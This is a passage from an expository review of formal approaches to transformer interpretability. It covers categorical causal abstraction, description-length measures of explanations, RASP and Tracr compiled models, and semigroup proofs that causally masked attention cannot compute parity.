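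One functor sends each query to the process by which the network answers it, and another sends it to the process by which the simpler model answers it. A natural transformation between these functors is a family of maps, one for each type of wire, that give the same result whether they are applied before or after the query is answered. Lorenz and Tull therefore describe abstractions as natural transformations between queries. They show that several earlier definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of this one, including those based on interchange interventions and on variables spread over many neurons.

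The definitions differ in how they match the two models' queries. An upward abstraction starts from a specific change to the network and translates it into a change to the simpler model. For example, setting S to 9 and setting S to 7 both translate to "set S to odd". A downward abstraction starts from the simpler model's query with the value left open, "set S to something", and finds the corresponding query in the network. Most earlier work used the upward form. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental because it relates the structures of the two models and not just particular values.

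Their new proposal is a stricter condition, component-level abstraction. Every component c of the high-level model must have a counterpart π(c), which is a diagram of network components, such that

c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c)

So simplifying must agree with running for each component separately, as well as for the queries.

To see how this is stricter, suppose the network stores x + y in one neuron and an unused copy of z in another, and gets the z for its final sum from elsewhere. An analyst claims that the two neurons together hold S, with a τ that reads only the first. Swapping the pair's values between inputs always gives the predicted output, because no later component reads the copy. But "add x and y" has no counterpart in the network, because a counterpart would have to compute both neurons from x and y alone, and the second depends on z. The analyst can fix the claim by dropping the second neuron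 from it.

Lorenz and Tull prove that, for causal models, the stricter condition corresponds to constraints on how one groups the low-level variables. They credit Englberger and Dhami with a definition that, after a correction, implicitly contains the same idea. It is an open question how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet the stricter condition.

Both conditions require of τ only that it can produce every high-level value. They don't limit how complicated τ can be, so they don't by themselves rule out maps flexible enough to fit an algorithm even to an untrained network.

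### The length of an explanation

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. In a 2026 workshop paper, Gauderis and colleagues start one step earlier. They look for a good way to divide the model into parts, which can then be used to propose candidate algorithms.

They distinguish two ways to explain a part. The map I_S assigns an explanation to the part according to its place in the diagram, and I_C assigns one according to what the part computes. The two must agree:

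I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ is the functor from the diagram to the functions. Suppose we label a box in the adding network "adds its inputs", but its trained weights are (1 0). The box then copies its first input, so the label breaks the condition. The condition also requires the same explanation for two boxes that compute the same function.

Gauderis and colleagues exclude vague labels by requiring each explanation to let a reader reconstruct the function it explains to within a tolerance ε. They argue that accurate accounts of the parts combine into an accurate account of the whole, but this is certain only if ε is zero. For example, if the account of one component is off by 0.01 and the next component multiplies its input by 50, the output is off by 0.5.

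To compare explanations that pass, they measure length in bits, following the principle of minimum description length. The full description of a model's behaviour has two parts:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation)

The first part is the explanation's complexity. The second is the information needed to correct the explanation, which is small when the explanation is faithful. Gauderis and colleagues fix the required faithfulness in advance, so they don't trade one part off against the other.

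Because complexity depends on the reader, they work with an upper bound:

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(how to interpret the parts)

The proof is that anyone who has the wiring, the parts and a method for interpreting them can work out the explanation, so the explanation's shortest description can't be longer than the descriptions of those three combined. The wiring and the parts make up the representation complexity, which one can calculate from the model. The method for interpreting them accounts for the interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader.

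A compressive refinement replaces the diagram with another that computes the same function and has no greater representation complexity. The new parts may be harder to understand, however, so the parsimony criterion requires the saving in representation complexity to be at least as large as the increase in interpretation complexity. This ensures that the total does not rise. A refinement that saves 300 bits of representation meets the criterion if the new parts take 200 more bits to interpret, but not if they take 400 more.

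The criterion only rearranges the definition of the total, so its usefulness depends on estimating the interpretation term, and the paper gives no procedure for that. Gauderis and colleagues instead describe a case in which the term can be ignored. If the code used to measure representation always gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, every compressive refinement satisfies the criterion. They suggest codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models. Whether such codes give shorter descriptions to the models people find easier to understand is an empirical question.

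A model that performs well must rely on regularities in its task, and people often use the same regularities to understand the task, which gives us a reason to hope that people can understand the model too. The "weak principle of explanatory optimism" is a conjecture along these lines, but none of the formal results depends on it.

### From 2,096 bits to 1,744

The paper's worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. The features arrive on three wires, which carry 8, 24 and 32 of them. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each box or wire costs 16. Gauderis and colleagues compare three diagrams:

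| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Shared features feed both answers | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Shared features feed only the animal answer | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The single box is a 4 × 64 matrix. In the second diagram, a box f compresses the combined 32 features on the first two wires into four shared features, using 4 × 32 = 128 weights. An animal box computes its two scores from these four features, using 8 weights. A colour box computes its two scores from the four shared features and the 32 features on the third wire, using 2 × 36 = 72 weights.

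In the third diagram, the colour box no longer reads the shared features. This removes one wire and 2 × 4 = 8 weights, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. A reader can now explain the animal answer from the first two wires and the colour answer from the third.

But we can make this last saving only if removing those eight weights leaves the output unchanged. The colour scores are

colour = H_shared · f(x₁, x₂) + H_own · x₃

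where H_shared contains the eight weights. If the four shared features can vary independently, the first term is zero for every input only if all eight weights are zero. With a tolerance, they could be slightly larger. The step from the first diagram to the second has a similar requirement, because the animal box doesn't read the third wire. The 64 weights that connect this wire to the animal scores in the large matrix must therefore be zero.

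So the saving comes from a fact about the trained weights. If the classifier used the shared features to decide on a colour, the 1,744-bit diagram would describe a different classifier. To find out whether it does, one has to inspect the weights or ablate the connection, because calculating the bits doesn't show this.

Gauderis and colleagues call their code naive and say that the exact number of bits it assigns to each part matters less than whether the total falls. Removing a wire and eight weights lowers the total however many bits each one takes. The first step, however, removes 48 weights, which saves 384 bits, but adds seven boxes and wires in total. If each box or wire took 55 bits, the additions would take 385 bits and the second diagram would no longer be shorter.

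Even the final diagram can be shortened. Since everything in this classifier is linear, we can multiply f and the animal box into a single 2 × 32 matrix. That leaves two boxes, five wires and 128 weights, which take 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits to describe. This simplification is easy to notice in a small linear example, but finding shorter diagrams for a transformer would require a search algorithm.

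A theorem from approximation theory gives some reason to think short diagrams exist. Danhofer and colleagues (2025) showed that every function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of parts, each with only a few inputs, and that deep networks of manageable size can approximate such functions. But a trained network may compute the function another way, and the theorem doesn't help find the parts.

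### What each kind of method can miss

Most interpretability methods also replace a model's original diagram with another one. Gauderis and colleagues rank them in five levels, according to how closely the new diagram has to follow the original:

| Level | Example | What has to match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, post-hoc | maps of which input pixels matter | nothing, as there is no diagram | differences between models that compute the same function by different mechanisms |
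| 1, architectural | attention heads | the diagram is the architecture itself | functional units that cross the boundaries between components or lie inside one |
| 2, piecewise | transcoders | each component's function | patterns that span several components, such as cross-layer superposition |
| 3, global | attribution graphs | only the whole model's function | what a particular original component does |
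| 4, intrinsic | weight-sparse transformers | nothing, as the new model is itself the object of study | how any existing model works |

From level 1 to level 4, the analyst has more freedom to find natural parts but can say less about the original components.

Some methods fall between levels. Ameisen and colleagues trained the cross-layer transcoders behind their attribution graphs to match the output of every MLP block, which is more than level 3 requires. But a single transcoder feature can contribute to many blocks, which level 2 doesn't allow. A level describes only what a method is meant to match, so a level-2 transcoder with large errors can be a worse guide to the model than a level-3 graph with small ones.

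### Attention as an endofunctor

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) applies category theory to attention. It treats a layer as a map with two kinds of input, weights and data. In a string diagram, the data enter on one wire and the weights on another. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys the general construction, known as Para. Composing two such maps gives a map with both sets of weights, and a separate kind of arrow can show that two maps share weights.

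O'Neill combines a head's query, key and value matrices into a single map with weights and claims that this map gives rise to an endofunctor, a functor from a category to itself. Stacking attention layers would then mean applying the endofunctor repeatedly. In this account, the circuits that Elhage and colleagues describe are compositions of maps with weights, and a virtual attention head is the composition of two heads.

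The framework covers only linear maps, so O'Neill leaves out softmax, layer normalisation and the activation functions in MLP blocks. This limit comes from the chosen category rather than from category theory itself, since other versions of Para allow nonlinear maps. But the restriction is a problem even for the QK circuit, because O'Neill treats the attention scores before the softmax as a linear function of the text's vectors, and they aren't. Each score multiplies a query by a key, so doubling all the vectors quadruples the scores, whereas a linear map would only double them.

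The proof of the main theorem also has a gap. An endofunctor F has to turn every map from X to X′ into a map from F(X) to F(X′), but the proof constructs a map that starts from the weights and X instead of from F(X). O'Neill then uses the endofunctor to prove that stacked layers form a free monad, so that second result is in doubt too.

Some of O'Neill's simpler claims hold. Reordering the tokens reorders the queries, keys and values in the same way, because the matrices that produce them act on each position separately. If the attention patterns are fixed, the OV circuits of successive heads compose as linear maps. This last result was already known from path expansion, which also gives separate terms for Q- and K-composition that O'Neill doesn't derive.

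### Giving every number a property

In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) also want to pair what a model computes with what it means, but without using category theory. In their account, a vector refers to an object, such as a token, and each position in the vector stands for a property. The number at that position is the property's value for that object.

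A weight matrix doesn't refer to any object. Each of its entries links an input property to a property that it implies, and the size of the entry is the strength of the implication. A layer then performs two calculations in parallel:

y_j = Σ_i x_i m_ij

R_j = ⊕_i (P_i ⊙ P_ij)

The first is ordinary matrix multiplication. In the second, P_i ⊙ P_ij is the property that input property P_i implies, and ⊕ combines the implied properties. Suppose a token has the value 0.8 for "person" and 0.1 for "animal", and both properties imply "alive" with strength 1. The first then gives the value 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the second gives the property "alive", because combining "alive" with "alive" gives "alive".

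Giunti and Garavaglia apply this to an attention head. They conclude that all the scores from one query are values of a single property, which combines the properties of the keys, and that the head's output has the properties of the value vectors, however many tokens contribute to it. Both conclusions would still hold if a function other than softmax normalised the scores. They apply to any head that meets the framework's conditions, so only the properties that someone assigns can distinguish an induction head from a head that copies names.

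The categorical account of the residual connection is harder to accept. Under this account, when a component adds its output to the residual stream, the sum takes on the properties of the component's output, not those of the stream. Suppose a position in the stream stands for "noun" and has the value 0.9, while the matching position in the component's output stands for "plural" and has the value 0. The sum is still 0.9, but it now counts as 0.9 of "plural", so the meaning has changed even though the component added 0. This conflicts with why paths are traced through the residual stream in the first place: earlier outputs stay there for later components to use.

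The assumption that every position has a property also fits trained transformers poorly, because of superposition and the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Giunti and Garavaglia state that they don't explain why a vector has one interpretation and not another. They ask what follows once someone has supplied the interpretations, but supplying them is most of the work for a trained model.

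### Is this only a new vocabulary?

None of these five works has an algorithm for finding circuits or a result on a trained transformer among its main contributions. They offer definitions and theorems:

| Framework | Main definitions | Main formal results |
|---|---|---|
| Tull and colleagues | compositional model, interpretation of a model | guarantees about outputs when the parts satisfy given equations |
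| Lorenz and Tull | abstraction as a natural transformation, component-level abstraction | earlier definitions are special cases; the component-level condition corresponds to conditions on the grouping |
| Gauderis and colleagues | compositional interpretation, compressive refinement | upper bound on complexity, parsimony criterion |
| O'Neill | linear parts of attention as a map with weights | behaviour when tokens change order; the endofunctor theorem has a gap |
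| Giunti and Garavaglia | paired calculations on values and properties | which properties the outputs of attention and residual connections have |

Much of the new language only renames what researchers already knew. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams of neural networks, decision trees and causal models correspond to well-known graphs. Analysts were patching activations and comparing the result with an algorithm's prediction before anyone described this as a natural transformation.

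Tull and colleagues say that string diagrams "upgrade" the familiar graphs. An ordinary graph shows which parts are connected, but finding out what the connections imply requires separate algebra. A string diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so redrawing it according to the rules is itself a proof. The rule behind virtual attention heads is a small example of this benefit, although Elhage and colleagues worked it out without string diagrams.

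Lorenz and Tull have a better answer, because their reformulation led to a new condition. They point out that researchers had several closely related definitions of causal abstraction and no agreement on when to use each. Writing these definitions in one form made it natural to ask whether the equation holds for each component. An explanation can pass intervention tests and still fail this component-level condition. To show that this matters in practice, someone would have to find an explanation of a trained transformer that passes the usual intervention tests, fails the component-level condition, and is misleading.

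Gauderis and colleagues argue that nobody can objectively verify or compare mechanistic explanations without a formal framework. Their measure could in principle be used to compare two decompositions of the same model, and one could then ask people whether they find the shorter one easier to understand. They also claim to clarify why sparsity and other kinds of compression tend to produce interpretable parts, but their explanation works only if the code used to measure length already gives shorter descriptions to parts people can interpret.

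They leave automating the search to future work and suggest using tensor networks for it. Dooms and colleagues' joint decomposition of a network that reads house numbers gives this idea some support, but only for a small image classifier without attention.

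## What can be proved about what stacked attention heads compute?

A circuit describes how one trained model performs one task. Researchers have also asked what a transformer of a given design could do under any choice of weights. They describe attention as a simple kind of program or machine and prove which tasks it can and can't perform.

### Attention as select and aggregate

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a programming language called RASP whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value per token position. The input provides two variables, the tokens and their indices, which count from 0.

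An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. To move information between positions, a program uses two operations that together act like an attention head. Select compares the key at every position with the query at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

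```
is_x  = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", it gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| frac | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

A RASP program also puts an upper limit on the number of layers a task needs, because an aggregate must come in a later layer than any aggregate whose result it uses. Reversing a string takes two layers in RASP. Position i needs the token at position length − 1 − i, so the program must first work out the length, which it does by averaging a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. For five letters the average is 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to reverse strings. Those of the predicted size averaged 99.9% accuracy, while those with one layer fewer averaged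 23.1%.

### Compiled models as test cases

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. Each select becomes a head's QK circuit, and the matching aggregate becomes that head's OV circuit. For the program above, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the result. An MLP block computes is_x, and a head in the next layer reads is_x through its values.

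A person wrote the circuit in such a model, so researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers it, as Conmy and colleagues did with ACDC. Mondorf and colleagues also compiled a program for the echo task that gave the right answer only 42% of the time. Their method reproduced this behaviour, including the mistakes, as a method meant to describe the model rather than the task should.

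Even in a compiled model, which edges belong to the circuit can depend on how they are ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares two versions of the true circuit for each of two compiled programs. One version contains the edges that matter when they are set to zero, and the other contains those that matter when they are patched with activations from another input. Three search methods recovered the true circuit perfectly when they used the matching kind of ablation. The two versions can differ if an edge always carries the same number, such as 1, because setting it to zero breaks the program but patching it changes nothing. This may be why ACDC recovered its compiled circuits when it used zeros but did poorly when it used counterfactual activations.

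Compiled models are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they performed the same interchange interventions on the transformer and the compiled program and penalised any difference between the outputs. Parts of the transformer outside the circuit could still affect the output, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change it caused.

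The collection has 85 models based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified indirect-object circuit. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep. EAP-IG came close to ACDC, and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model.

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar". A method that fails them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but it may pass them and still not work on a real model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

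### A head as a finite memory

RASP is useful for showing that a transformer can do something. To prove that it can't, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, describe each attention head as a small machine that reads a text from left to right. They make four assumptions:

- All arithmetic has a fixed precision, however long the text is.
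- Attention is causally masked, so no token can attend to a later one.
- The model has no positional embeddings.
- Each head adds up its sums in a fixed order, from the first token to the last.

For a given query, the softmax average is a fraction n/d. Both numbers start at 0, and each new token with value v updates them:

n ← n + e^score · v

d ← d + e^score

In "Dogs often bark", the three tokens had exponentiated scores of 8, 1 and 1 for the query at "bark", and their values were 1, 0 and 0. The pair (n, d) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (8, 8), then (8, 9), then (8, 10), so the output is 8/10 = 0.8.

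With fixed precision, n and d can each take only finitely many values. The head's memory consists of one such pair for every possible query, since a later token might use any query. If two texts leave a head with the same memory, the head will give the same outputs on every continuation. This memory doesn't grow with the text, unlike the list of past keys and values that a model stores when it runs.

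### Semigroups, direct products and wreath products

Each token changes a head's memory, and making two changes in a row is itself a change. Such changes form a semigroup, a set with an associative way of combining two elements, so that (xy)z = x(yz).

Take a memory with two states, "no" and "yes". One semigroup has the changes "keep", which does nothing, and "set", which turns either state into "yes". Another has "keep" and "flip", which swaps the states:

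| First change, then second | keep/set memory | keep/flip memory |
|---|---|---|
| keep, then keep | keep | keep |
| keep, then the other change | set | flip |
| the other change, then keep | set | flip |
| the other change twice | set | keep |

The second semigroup is a group, because every change can be undone. In the first, nothing can undo "set".

Heads in the same layer update their memories independently. Their joint memory is a list of the separate ones, and the changes to it belong to the direct product of the heads' semigroups. A head in a later layer is different, because what it receives depends on what earlier heads have stored. The wreath product describes this arrangement. Its elements are pairs (s, φ), where s changes the first memory and φ gives a change to the second memory for each state of the first:

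(z₁, z₂) · (s, φ) = (z₁·s, z₂·φ(z₁))

Suppose we want to detect "aa" in a string of a's and b's. The first memory stores the last letter, and the second is a keep/set memory for whether "aa" has occurred. Reading an "a" puts "a" in the first memory, and it sets the second only if the first already held "a". Reading a "b" puts "b" in the first and keeps the second. If the first memory starts at "b", the string "abaa" gives:

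| Letter read | a | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter before | b | a | b | a |
| Change to second memory | keep | keep | keep | set |
| "aa" seen? | no | no | no | yes |

The direct product of these two semigroups has 2 × 2 = 4 elements. The wreath product has 2 × 2² = 8, because the change to the second memory can depend on which of its two states the first memory is in.

In a transformer, the first memory could belong to a previous-token head and the second to a head in the next layer that uses its output. A string diagram would show that the two are connected, while the wreath product describes what the pair can store. MLP blocks, layer normalisation and the residual connection help determine φ, but they add no memory because they work on one position at a time.

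### Four kinds of attention

Nowak and colleagues use this description to work out which languages a transformer can recognise. Here a language is any set of strings, and recognising it means answering correctly whether a string belongs to the set, for strings of every length. They prove four limits:

| Attention | What the model can store | Class of languages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the previous token | a fixed number of recent tokens | definite | strings that end in "ab" |
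| "Sharp" soft attention | a checklist whose marks can't be removed | R-trivial | strings that contain an "a" |
| Previous-token in lower layers, sharp above | a checklist of short patterns | locally R-trivial | strings that contain "aa" |
| Full soft attention | also values that can be overwritten | star-free | strings of a's, b's and c's in which the last letter other than "c" is "a" |

Sharp and full soft attention differ because of rounding. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, 8,192 + 1 gives 8,192, so once d has reached 8,192, a token with a weight of 1 no longer changes it. Sharp attention ignores such a token completely, but in full attention the token can still change n, which makes overwriting possible. Suppose n holds −1, 0 or 1. A token with value 4,096 brings n to 4,096 in all three cases, and a token with value −4,096 then brings it to 0, erasing the old content. Another token can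 then write a 1.

Li and Cotterell had already derived the R-trivial limit for soft attention in 2025, using a different method. According to Nowak and colleagues, the limit applies to sharp attention, and soft attention can do more with ordinary left-to-right rounding. However, it does so by storing information in rounding errors, which a model seems unlikely to rely on.

The four limits are also tight, which means some transformer can recognise each language in the class. Tightness needs a strong extra assumption, called free wiring, that the maps computing queries, keys and values and the maps between layers can be any functions. An MLP block of a given size can't compute every function, so the limits are more informative about real architectures than their tightness is.

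### Why no number of layers can compute parity

The parity task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The obvious machine stores one bit, which it flips when it reads a 1 and keeps when it reads a 0. These two operations, keep and flip, form a group. One can recover the same group from any machine that solves the task by taking some of the possible changes to its memory and counting those with the same effect on parity as a single change.

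In a group like this, repeating a change may never settle down. Flipping once, twice and three times gives flip, keep and flip again. Nowak and colleagues prove that a soft-attention head always settles: for every change s to its memory there is a number N such that

s^N = s^(N+1)

Such semigroups are called aperiodic. The proof works because adding a fixed amount and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If x ≤ y, then x + c is still no larger than y + c after rounding. Any sequence of such steps also preserves order, so it can't produce a flip, which would send 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. If the first repetition of a sequence of tokens raises n, later repetitions can't lower it, and vice versa. Since n has only finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. So does d, which can only rise.

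Putting heads side by side doesn't help, because if each memory settles, so does the whole list. Stacking layers doesn't help either. Nowak and colleagues take this from established semigroup theory, but it can also be shown directly. When an element (s, φ) of a wreath product is repeated, the first memory eventually stays at a fixed state z. From then on, every repetition makes the same change φ(z) to the second memory. That change comes from an aperiodic semigroup, so the second memory settles too. The argument extends to any depth by treating the first two layers as one, adding a third, and so on.

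A transformer of this kind will therefore eventually give the same answer after every further 1 in a long run of 1s, although the right answer keeps alternating. More heads, wider layers and larger MLP blocks can't prevent this. The same argument shows that such a transformer can't count modulo any other number greater than 1. It could still compute parity correctly up to some length, since a head may settle only after many tokens.

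What can be proved depends heavily on the assumptions. Nowak and colleagues contrast their result with 2023 work by Liu and colleagues, which allows precision to grow and the weights to depend on the length of the input. Under those assumptions, transformers can recognise a larger class of languages that includes parity.

Positional embeddings also break the proof. Without them, the string "11" is just the string "1" twice, so the second 1 changes the memory in the same way as the first. With them, the model receives two different inputs, (1, position 1) and then (1, position 2), so the argument about repeating one change no longer applies. In a string made up only of 1s, an embedding that marks even positions would show whether the number of 1s is even. The problem goes beyond the proof, because a model with unlimited position information can recognise languages that no finite-memory machine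 can. The theorems therefore don't cover GPT-2 small, which adds a position vector to every token. Nowak and colleagues think the framework could be extended to embeddings that repeat or take finitely many values.

They also say the method is meant for proving limits, not for listing a trained model's semigroup, because a head has an enormous number of possible memory states.

### Processing an input in separate pieces

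Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, proves another negative result, which is easy to misread as saying that attention heads can't be composed. It actually concerns inputs. Suppose we cut an input into two segments, w₁ and w₂, process each alone, and join the results:

D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂)

The operation ⊕ may join the two outputs but may not let one segment affect the other's part. The theorem is that, for almost all weights, a network with a softmax attention layer over the whole input doesn't satisfy this equation. Softmax gives every available token a weight above zero, so changing a token in one segment changes what tokens in the other segment receive. The proof uses tokens in w₁ that attend to w₂, which a causal mask would forbid. For a causally masked model, one would have to apply the same reasoning to tokens in w₂ that attend to w₁.

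This mixing is usually the reason for having attention. If we cut the Mary-and-John sentence after "store", the second segment is "John gave a drink to", which gives no clue that the next word is "Mary". A model that processed the segments separately couldn't answer, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found can, because its heads carry information across the cut. So composition between a network's parts can be what makes it violate Sargsyan's equation.

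A second theorem adds the requirement that inputs with the same meaning produce the same output, as "ab" and "ba" should when order doesn't matter. Sargsyan claims that no weights satisfy both requirements. But the proof assumes that different tokens in one segment always lead to different attention outputs in the other, which is false if the value matrix is zero. The comparison is also uneven, because attention has to give identical outputs for equivalent inputs, while Sargsyan's own architecture only has to give outputs that can be continuously deformed into each other.

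To test the theory, Sargsyan trained networks to trace loops around two touching circles, with words such as "abba" specifying which circle to follow at each step. The training words had one or two letters. On ten-letter words, a network that draws each letter's loop separately and joins them had an error per step of 0.054, compared with 0.537 for a transformer. The first network had the rule for combining loops built in, and the transformer was already far worse on two-letter words (0.152 against 0.002), so new combinations don't explain all of its error.

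Sargsyan acknowledges that a transformer can learn to satisfy the equation approximately. The influence between segments can become very small during training, though nothing guarantees it will stay small on longer inputs. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Tang and colleagues and Exoo and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to handle most new combinations.

### What training actually finds

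An impossibility proof applies to every trained model that meets its assumptions. For example, if a model has no positional embeddings and meets the other three conditions, no circuit in it can compute parity at every length. We learn much less about trained models from a proof that something is possible, because training may produce a different solution or none.

Weiss and colleagues saw this when they trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs. Most models were over 99% accurate, but the attention patterns fully matched the program for only one task, counting how often each letter occurs when the input has a start token. For reversal, the second layer selected the opposite position exactly as in the program, but the first layer seemed to find the length differently, by attending more to the last position.

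The most surprising result was for sorting. The RASP program needs two layers, but one-layer transformers trained only on the answers still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was fairly even across the input, which suggests that they counted each letter and computed the sorted string from the counts. That method only works because the alphabet is small. The architecture could also run the original program, since a model trained to match the program's attention patterns as well as its answers reached over 99% accuracy.

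Even a model that starts with the right program can depart from it during training. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of a compiled sorting model by training a single matrix and leaving all other weights fixed. They also penalised differences from the original at every layer. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original model stored each token's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

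Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction and extract programs from trained transformers. They first translate the whole model into a variant of RASP that uses softmax averages. The translation is exact if a fixed linear map can replace layer normalisation. Like path expansion, the translation gives each path its own variable. For example, a first-layer head gets four selectors because its query and key can each depend on a token or a position. It also gets two outputs, one for the tokens it collects and one for the positions.

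The resulting program grows exponentially with the size of the model, so Huang and colleagues prune it with interventions and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations where they can. They accept the shorter program if its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every scored position.

They tested small GPT-2-style models, with positional embeddings, on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. When a model still worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method often found a short program for it. Some programs copied text with induction heads, and others used counting to find the majority symbol or check brackets. Such a program describes what the model does at any length it can handle, whereas a typical circuit may hold only for one sentence template.

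The method didn't produce a short, faithful program for models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models use more entangled mechanisms. That fits the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. But the method can only find programs built from a fixed set of operations, and its linear replacement for layer normalisation tends to work best on the models that do generalise, so some of the failures may come from translating the model into a program.
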